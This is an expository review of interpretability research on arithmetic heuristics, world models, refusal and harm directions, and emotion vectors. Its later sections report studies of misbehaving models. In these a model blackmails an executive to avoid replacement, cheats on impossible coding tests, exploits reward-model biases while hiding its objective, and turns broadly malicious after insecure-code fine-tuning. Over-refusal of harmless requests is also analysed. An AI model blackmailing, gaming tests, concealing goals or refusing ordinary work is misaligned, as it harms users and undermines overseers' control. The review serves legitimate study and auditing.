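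The researchers described their work as an interim report and could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. One reader argued that the transformer architecture may make such an algorithm hard to implement. A person can work out the board after move 21 from the board after move 20, but a transformer finishes computing the move-20 board only in its later layers, too late for the early layers that start on the move-21 board to use it. Rules that are probably right given partial information may be a sensible alternative.

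### Rules that add up to 158

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for heuristics in four language models trained on general text: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it receives 226 without separate digits and has to produce 158 in one step.

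The researchers swapped in activations from other sums and found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the "=" sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of the performance. One of them fires strongly for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others fire when the first number is even. Some neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers supply features to later layers rather than making any answer more likely themselves.

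The answer comes from adding up these pushes. Leaving aside the rest of the network, the score of a possible answer r is

score(r) = Σ aₙ · wₙ(r), summed over neurons n

where aₙ is how strongly neuron n fires on this prompt and wₙ(r) is how much it promotes r. Suppose only three rules fire on 226 − 68. One promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 165, and the third promotes results ending in 8. If each adds 2 to the score, 158 scores 6 and no other number scores more than 4. That puts 158 first, but the standard conversion to probabilities gives it only about 13%, because 999 other numbers share the rest. If each rule adds 4, its probability rises to 73%. A model therefore needs either strong rules or many weak ones.

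To count the rules, Nikankin and colleagues listed the types of pattern they could recognize and wrote a program to match neurons to them. The program matched a neuron to a heuristic if there was enough overlap between the prompts that most activated the neuron and the prompts the heuristic should cover. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. About half a million additions have operands and answers that Llama 3 8B represents as single tokens, which is too many for these neurons to memorize one sum each.

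Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that the type should cover by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. Other rules still promoted the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. Silencing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than silencing the same number from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. They found no sign that the model had first used a different method and later abandoned it.

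The parts of the network that the researchers identified scored 0.96 on a scale where the whole model scores 1. The scale compares the score of the right answer with the highest score, so 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of answers were correct, and a value slightly below 1 may mean that a wrong number scored highest. The account also explains the models' mistakes less well than their successes. Prompts that a model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that mistakes happen when too few rules apply. The rules' total push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

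### 36 + 59 and a carry that the trace does not contain

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which approximates the model's neurons with a larger set of features, here 30 million, that are rarely active and often easier to interpret. The method then tracks how these features contribute to one another on a particular prompt.

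For 36 + 59, the trace shows two parallel paths. One combines approximate values, near 36 and near 60, into a rough total in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to produce an answer ending in 5. If the rough path narrows the total to ten neighbouring numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9), but the trace contains no such carry.

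Nothing in particular about training makes the model's explanation match its method. The model learned to add by predicting correct totals, and it learned to explain addition by predicting what people write, which is usually about carrying. The knowledge that produces the answer is procedural, because the computation that produces the explanation does not use it. The explanation is wrong about how the model reached its answer, but it describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, and the model might follow that method if it wrote out the digits one step at a time.

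Someone who believed the explanation would also look for the wrong mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes an answer ten too low, and can happen only when the last digits add up to ten or more. An error in the rough estimate could make the answer ten too low or too high, whether or not the sum requires a carry.

One trace is limited evidence that the model doesn't use a carry. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They check their findings by changing features in the original model, but this can't reveal a mechanism that the trace missed. The mismatch also concerns only one explanation of one sum. Researchers test self-knowledge more broadly by training a habit into a model and then asking the model about it.

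### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the activations for a number a are well described by

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T is like a dial that makes one full turn every T numbers, while a gives a position along a line. Turning while moving forward traces a helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum, 540°, is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks.

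To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and overwrote that number's activations with the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the right number's actual activations raised it by 8.34, and inserting a standard statistical summary of them, with as many dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the activations themselves. The standard summary did better than the helix on three other tasks, including integer division, so the models' representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix misses.

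The evidence that training can produce a general algorithm is stronger in small networks. Researchers have trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, in which totals wrap around as they do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Ziming Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that such networks succeed on sums that were not in their training data when they learn to represent numbers on a circle. Nanda and colleagues then described one algorithm, the Clock method, and another group found that some networks use a different one, which they named Pizza.

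In the language models, the step that combines the two numbers is still unexplained. Adding angles requires something like

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed which layers receive the helices for a and b and which layers output the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the calculation that produces the helix for a + b from the other two. A bag of heuristics might perform this calculation.

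The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark model a neuron's input as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. A wave of period 10 in a + b peaks whenever the total ends in a particular digit, and a wave of period 100 peaks over a range of totals. A researcher who charted neurons one at a time could label a neuron driven by the first wave "result ends in 5" and one driven by the second "result between 80 and 110". Nikankin and colleagues described their neurons this way, and they regard wave-like features as one part of a larger mechanism. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit either account. One resembles the dial with period 10, and the other could use the position along the line.

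The disagreement is therefore about how tightly the neurons are organized. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with their fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance, so irregular rules could account for some of the rest. They accept that a model could use the Clock alongside other methods. The case for the Clock is weakest in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the total matters less than in the other two models. Llama 3.1 8B is also the most accurate of the three, getting 98.0% of the sums right, while the others get about 80%.

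### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = G · m₁m₂ / r², that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

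They then trained the network briefly to predict forces. If it already represented masses and distances in a usable form, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by these predictions in five samples of solar systems. One sample gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and the other four gave four different formulas. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities found Newton's law every time.

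The formulas are weak evidence for piecemeal heuristics, though Vafa and colleagues conclude from them that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. All five samples were drawn at random from one set of test systems, so a network with different rules for different kinds of solar system should have produced much the same mixture in each. The search probably returned a new formula for each sample because it was fitting noise. The experiment shows that the network did not transfer a force law to the new task, but it gives little evidence of what the network uses instead.

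They also tested networks trained on Othello by training each one further on 100 examples with arbitrary yes-or-no labels, where move lists leading to the same board always had the same label. If a network organizes its knowledge by boards, it should then give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. The table shows the transformer's scores on these two measures (1 is perfect) and how accurately it learned three real facts about the board in separate training.

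| | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers | Which colour has more tiles | Top or bottom half has more black tiles | Which colour has more edge tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on moves | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Trained on moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

Training on moves did not improve either score, but it made the facts about the board much easier to learn, so it must have given the network something useful that the two scores don't measure. The trained network was more likely to give the same answer for two different boards when both had the same legal moves. This is consistent with the network having neurons that detect patterns for particular moves, since it was trained only to predict legal moves and other differences between boards are of little help with that.

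Three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mostly failed to infer forces from orbits. Vafa and colleagues gave them 10 of the 450 values for each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces. All three models date from the first half of 2025, and the test was too small to show much about language models in general.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the orbit network's failure on the format of its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the network received. When it received 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions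 of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With 2 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

Two positions leave few alternatives to calculating force, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

and acceleration depends on force. The sun's pull also followed the same formula in every simulated orbit, so force depended only on where the planet was. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so it remains to be tested whether editing the force would change the predicted path. They add that the network "knows" the force without being able to state Newton's equations.

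The network with 100 positions predicted more accurately, even though it represented force less precisely. An ellipse compactly describes every orbit in the data, so this network apparently has neither Newton's law nor a bag of heuristics. Researchers who don't find the algorithm they expected still have to rule out other algorithms before concluding that the network has none.

### How to tell a bag of rules from an algorithm

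An algorithm should have a much shorter description than the cases it covers, but a long list of rules can have a short description too. All 1,036 legality patterns in Othello follow from one sentence, even if the network stores them separately. Similarly, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes how tiles flip using rules in a common format, each specifying a square, a direction and a number of tiles. How the description grows with the task is therefore more informative. The instructions for carrying are the same length for three digits as for thirty, whereas a list of rules such as "result between 150 and 180" needs new entries for every new range. A network of fixed size handles only a limited range, so this comparison depends on how researchers extend their description beyond it.

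Accuracy on familiar cases does not show whether a network uses one algorithm or many small rules. Othello-GPT is almost always right although it seems to use narrow rules, while GPT-J gets about a fifth of its sums wrong although it may use the Clock algorithm. An unfamiliar case can reveal the difference, as with the two robot arms. Suppose something knocks a planet onto a new orbit. A network that calculates force from the last two positions should predict the new path as soon as it has received two positions after the collision. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions should go wrong for some time, because most of them belong to the old orbit. For addition, larger numbers are the obvious test, but the language models split these into several symbols and may process them differently.

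Interventions are the best way to tell an algorithm from a collection of narrow rules, because an algorithm has intermediate results that later steps use. Changing one of these results should change the output to match, whatever the input. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The trace also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both a general two-step method and a narrow rule. Removing a narrow rule should mainly hurt performance on the cases it covers, and Nikankin and colleagues found this for arithmetic.

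By this standard, the Othello network mixes rules with an algorithm. Its board works as a shared intermediate result, since editing the board changes the predicted moves to match, but narrow rules fill in the board and other narrow rules use it to predict moves. Addition may work the same way, with the helix as the shared format. It is therefore best to ask whether each step uses rules or an algorithm.

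Interventions can also reveal a goal, though none of the arithmetic or Othello experiments did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and strengthened those for "green", which changed the probable last word of the second line. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined, and report that the model uses them to compose the words leading up to the rhyme. These features come close to explicitly representing a goal for the length of one line.

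## Conditions that raise an alarm in chat models

Some signals in chat models resemble the alarm in Ruthenis's camper more than they resemble Claude's rhyme features. They switch on under certain conditions and change what the model does next, but they may not represent the purpose of the change. Researchers have studied signals that respond to harmful requests, unfamiliar names and situations that would distress a person.

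### Harmful, or merely refused

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) linked refusal to one direction in a model's activations, a pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Harmful requests and refused requests are mostly the same, so a pattern that accompanies refusal will also accompany harmfulness. Later researchers often assumed that the pattern represented harmfulness, but this overlap makes it hard to tell which of the two it represents. The maze network posed the same problem as long as the cheese was always near the corner.

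Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying the models' mistakes. For three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2), they collected harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They recorded activations at the end of the user's message, and again at the end of the fixed symbols that chat software adds after the message to mark where the reply begins. At each place they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests (μ_H) and for accepted harmless ones (μ_A). They then scored any other request, with activations h, by

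s = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_A)

where cos is 1 if two patterns point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

At the end of the message, the score mostly depended on whether the request was harmful. Harmless requests scored as harmless even when the model went on to refuse them, and harmful requests that the model accepted mostly scored as harmful. After the added symbols, the score depended instead on whether the model was about to refuse.

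The evidence is better for wrong refusals than for wrong acceptances. Zhao and colleagues used the first score, averaged over all layers, to detect harm. For harmless requests that the models had refused, it was correct 100% of the time for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. For harmful requests that the models had accepted, it was correct 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may therefore have accepted many of these harmful requests because the harm signal was weak.

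The harmful and harmless examples also came largely from different collections, so the score could partly reflect differences in style between the collections. To address this, Zhao and colleagues ran a second experiment. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A push towards harmfulness should favour "Certainly", while a push towards refusal should favour "No".

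When the request was harmless, Qwen2 normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction to its activations changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No", which proves little because that was already the answer. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly". This is stronger evidence that this direction does not represent harm, because subtracting a harm direction should have made a harmless request look even safer. When the request was harmful, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

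Without the extra question, adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each direction, the harm direction produced refusals in 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%. The harm direction had a much smaller effect in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that harm is one input to refusal and is sometimes not enough to cause it alone.

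A harmful request triggers two signals in the model, one that represents harm and another that makes the model more likely to decline. A developer who sees a mistaken reply can therefore check which of the two went wrong. A monitor could also directly read the harm signal, which stayed almost unchanged after further training taught the models to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and warn that larger models may differ.

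The harm signal seems to be built from more specific signals. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for particular dangers, which respond mostly to ordinary text on those subjects. These activate general features for harmful requests, which lead to refusal. A combination of topics can also trigger refusal. The model will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. When the researchers extracted features using only pretraining text, they found very few refusal features. This suggests that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to refusal.

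None of these experiments found a representation of an outcome, such as nobody getting hurt, that the model could pursue by other means. Avoiding harm may be only an implicit goal. Researchers could test this with requests where declining would do more harm than answering, such as a question about a poison from someone whose child has just swallowed it. A model that uses the goal of avoiding harm to decide should answer, whereas one that only links dangerous subjects to refusal should decline.

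### False alarms

Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", an ordinary trading strategy, and declined to give the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". The words "strangle" and "sever" apparently triggered the refusals. Requests like these usually scored low for harm, so the model seems to have had the information that they were safe but not used it when deciding whether to refuse. The overtrained rats similarly pressed for pellets they no longer wanted.

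A chat model may refuse harmless requests because it learned too broad a condition from its training examples. Training rewards a refusal equally whether the model responds to the harm or to the wording around it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a trigger as the wording left in a harmful training request after the openly harmful words are removed. If many such requests began "Write a convincing letter that", for example, a model could learn to refuse to write letters. In the model's activations, the harmless requests it refused lay closer to such triggers than the ones it accepted did.

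Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that a single direction captured refusals of harmful requests whatever the task, while false alarms (refusals of harmless requests) differed from task to task. The activations for false alarms stayed among those of other harmless requests for the same task. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that both kinds of refusal look alike just before the reply, because that score only measured which of two averages a request was closer to. Requests closer to the same average could still differ in other ways. If Maskey and colleagues are right, developers can't remove false alarms just by reducing refusal in general, and will have to correct them task by task.

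### Declining until a name is familiar

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the signal for declining to answer a question seems to be on by default, and recognizing a name turns it off.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it an unfinished sentence outside the chat format, saying that Batkin "plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. This was reasonable, since a sentence that starts this way nearly always goes on to name a sport. The model only later learned to decline such questions, for its role as an assistant.

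A trace of the model shows that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for known names and known answers, which inhibit both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

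Interventions supported most of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

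When this circuit misfires, the model can invent an answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the known-name and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and they inhibited the features for declining. The model then had to give some title, and a famous one from his field was a plausible guess. When the researchers weakened the known-answer features enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

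A model that recognizes a name usually knows the fact in question too, but not always. Another group had found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. According to *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), they counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Features chosen this way separate familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but could easily miss the difference between a fact the model knows about Karpathy and one it doesn't. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature did make Gemma decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent details about a player who does not exist. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* treats it as a separate question whether the model relies on these features when nobody is altering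 them.

Any such circuit has to balance invented answers against needless refusals. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, classifies each response as correct, invented or declined. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were both correct in 38.8% of cases, but Llama invented answers in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%. Llama therefore declined about 31% of the time, and Gemma under 3%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS-20B declined between 49% and 56% of the questions, probably including some they could have answered.

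A model that declines a question can still make false claims in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports on 64 replies in which models declined questions about things that do not exist. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or invented. If the same kind of circuit is at work in these models, it may control whether the model answers the question but not each claim that follows.

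Accuracy is at most an implicit goal of this circuit. If it were an explicit goal, the model would have to check whether it could name any paper by Karpathy, and the trace shows no sign of one. The model may still contain such a check that the method missed.

### Fear of a large dose

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied signals with much broader conditions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, and told it never to name the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

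vector for "afraid" = mean activations in "afraid" stories − mean over all emotions

They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

To test whether the vectors respond to more than emotional words, the researchers changed only the numbers in a message. In one message, the user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. Early layers showed no clear difference at the changed digit, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was stronger for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. The user expresses no fear, so the signal reflects the danger of the situation. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, "afraid" grows stronger and "calm" weaker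 as the dose rises.

The signals are also short-lived. They track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, and the same vectors serve for the user, the assistant and characters in stories. Their strength just before a reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for their strength at the end of the user's message. The researchers looked for a signal that tracked one speaker's mood throughout a conversation, but found none that worked on ordinary text. The model could still attend to earlier parts of the conversation and activate the same emotion again.

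In one experiment, the signals raised or lowered the model's preference for an activity. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and calculated an Elo rating for each, as for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector only while the model read about certain activities raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

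Two other experiments tested for blackmail and cheating. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company, learns that another system is about to replace it, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognizes the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. In the second, the model has to write a program that sums a list faster than any honest method can. The test lists rise in equal steps, so it can cheat with a formula that would fail on other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% as large as a typical activation.

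| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Steering in the two directions had opposite effects, whereas simply damaging the model would probably have had similar effects in both. The individual rates come from one scenario and one task, but the cheating rate also rose across seven impossible coding tasks, from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In the list task, steering towards "desperate" left no visible sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning, so reading it would not have revealed the signal.

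Stronger steering towards an emotion did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards "calm" prevented misconduct in the table, but it also made the model more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, as did "happy" and "loving". With extra "loving", for example, the model encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Steering away from these three emotions made the model harsher.

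The condition here is a kind of situation, the signal is the emotion vector, and the action depends on the context. The "desperate" vector led to a threat in one setting and a dishonest program in the other. The setting supplied the aim, which was to prevent the replacement in the first case and to pass the tests in the second. The vector changed how the model pursued these aims but does not seem to represent them. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they note that many other mechanisms presumably contribute to behaviour as complex as blackmail.

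### One direction or several mechanisms

Researchers found most of these signals by averaging over many examples, and an average can blend mechanisms that happen to occur together. The stories about desperate characters probably also contained more deadlines, higher stakes and fewer ways out than the other stories. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, which fits any of these. A vector that blends all three could still steer the model, and the experiments would not show which part changed its behavior.

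Refusal is the best-studied example. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that each influence refusal, chosen so that they barely affect one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes that all refusals share a core of features, and that each category has further features that shape how the model words its refusal. On this account, the single direction found in 2024 was real but incomplete, and many different conditions can trigger the same refusal response.

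A more basic doubt is whether the emotion vectors represent emotions at all. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the model's activations with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. He averaged these over each story, ignoring word order. For twelve emotions, in stories written to the same instructions, a story about a given emotion scored higher for it than a story about another emotion 84% to 88% of the time. Stories about grief and stories about joy use different words even when they never name the feeling. A vector's ability to sort stories by emotion is therefore weak evidence that the model represents more than associations between words.

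The dose test is harder to explain this way, because the danger depends on how the number combines with the drug. Barenholtz also leaves the effects of steering out of his argument. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) does address them, and objects that a feature for the meaning of "fear" could change a model's output simply because the model uses meanings to predict text. This is a good objection to attributing an emotion to the model, but it matters less to whether the vector is a signal that changes behaviour, since the model's behaviour in these tests is the text it predicts. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, sets a higher standard. In animals, an emotion reorganizes attention, decision speed and motivation, and he finds that Claude's vectors change its output without reorganizing it in this way.

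Other studies have steered models with emotions, but the size of an effect can mislead. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models, and all of them shifted in the expected direction. Similar pushes changed the measured emotion by 17 units in one case and 7,591 in another, but most of the difference came from how each model's activations are arranged, not from how strongly it represents emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a push towards joy left the text fluent, while a push towards anger turned it into garbled profanity. Three raters who did not know which text was which still agreed on the intended tone, so a steered model can pass a test of tone even when its text is garbled.

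Researchers could find out what the "desperate" vector responds to by varying its likely triggers one at a time. They could give the model a tight deadline for something trivial, or a grave problem with plenty of time to solve it. If the vector rose only when a situation was grave, urgent and without an honest way out, "desperate" would be a fair name for it. If a deadline alone raised it, the vector would be closer to a signal of urgency.

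## Separate trained habits and the single aim behind them

Training often gives a model several habits at once. Each may keep firing on its own condition, or the habits may come to depend on something they share. Ruthenis expected a capable agent to work out a purpose that would explain its habits and then pursue that purpose directly. But habits can also appear together because one kind of character would have them all, or because similar inputs trigger them. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to test a model in situations its training examples did not cover.

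### Fifty-two biases and a reason to exploit them

Many chat models learn from a reward model, a network that scores replies in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, and a chat model can earn higher scores by exploiting them, for example by flattering users. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so. They gave it documents about 52 biases, trained it to exploit some of them, and held others back for testing.

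Suppose the documents claim that reward models give higher scores to replies ending in a proverb, and no training example ends in one. A model with only separate habits has no reason to start quoting proverbs, but a model that aims for high scores can combine that aim with the documents' claim and start doing so, much as the moderately trained rats combined "pressing yields pellets" with "pellets are bad".

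*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a public version of the model and argues from tests of generalization that the model has internalized its objective. If a model exploits biases it never practised exploiting, it has learned more than a list of practised responses. But training on documents alone can also install a behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an assistant called PRISM-4 had shown some behaviour, and this was enough to make a model show the behaviour when prompted to act as PRISM-4. A model might likewise quote proverbs because it was trained on documents saying that models like it do so. A fair test would compare the model with a copy that was trained on the documents but never practised exploiting any bias.

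Even a large difference between the two copies would not show where the aim came from. Value compilation requires a model to find a common purpose by reflecting on its own habits, but this model did not have to, because the documents supplied the story that connects the biases. A devaluation test would at least show whether the model uses the purpose. The experimenter could state in the prompt that reward models now penalize proverbs. If the model then stopped quoting them without further training, and also dropped practised habits when told that these were no longer rewarded, it would probably be using an aim. If the practised habits continued, they would resemble the lever presses of the overtrained rats.

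Marks and colleagues also ran a blind auditing game in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that success was not guaranteed even after tens of researcher-hours. One technique from the game is to prompt the model to write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something when replying as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

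AI agents have since played the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to get stuck on early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

Kocher and colleagues automate part of the search by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. For each possible next word v (strictly, a token) after a text x, they calculate

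Δ(v, x) = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

Auditors count which words rise most often across ordinary web text. In models with implanted biases, one pass found words related to roughly a third of the biases. This gives auditors a place to start but doesn't identify the aim behind the biases. Fifty-two biases may have nothing in common except that reward models favour them, so an auditor could list every one and still miss the connection.

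### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant returns code with security holes, without mentioning them. They gave the model no story connecting this habit to any other, but it then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

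The model still answered most questions acceptably. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. The 20% figure therefore overstates how often the model misbehaved across a wider range of questions.

Two control models showed almost no broad misalignment. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but in its training examples the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant must have bad intentions to plant security holes unasked, but not to write insecure code for a teacher.

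*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not cause it. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

They also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. In the fine-tuning experiment, GPT-4o had been instructed to write the bad advice, and those texts could have carried traces of a broader malice, which the fine-tuned version then copied. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than text, yet o3-mini also became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

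### A cast of characters from pretraining

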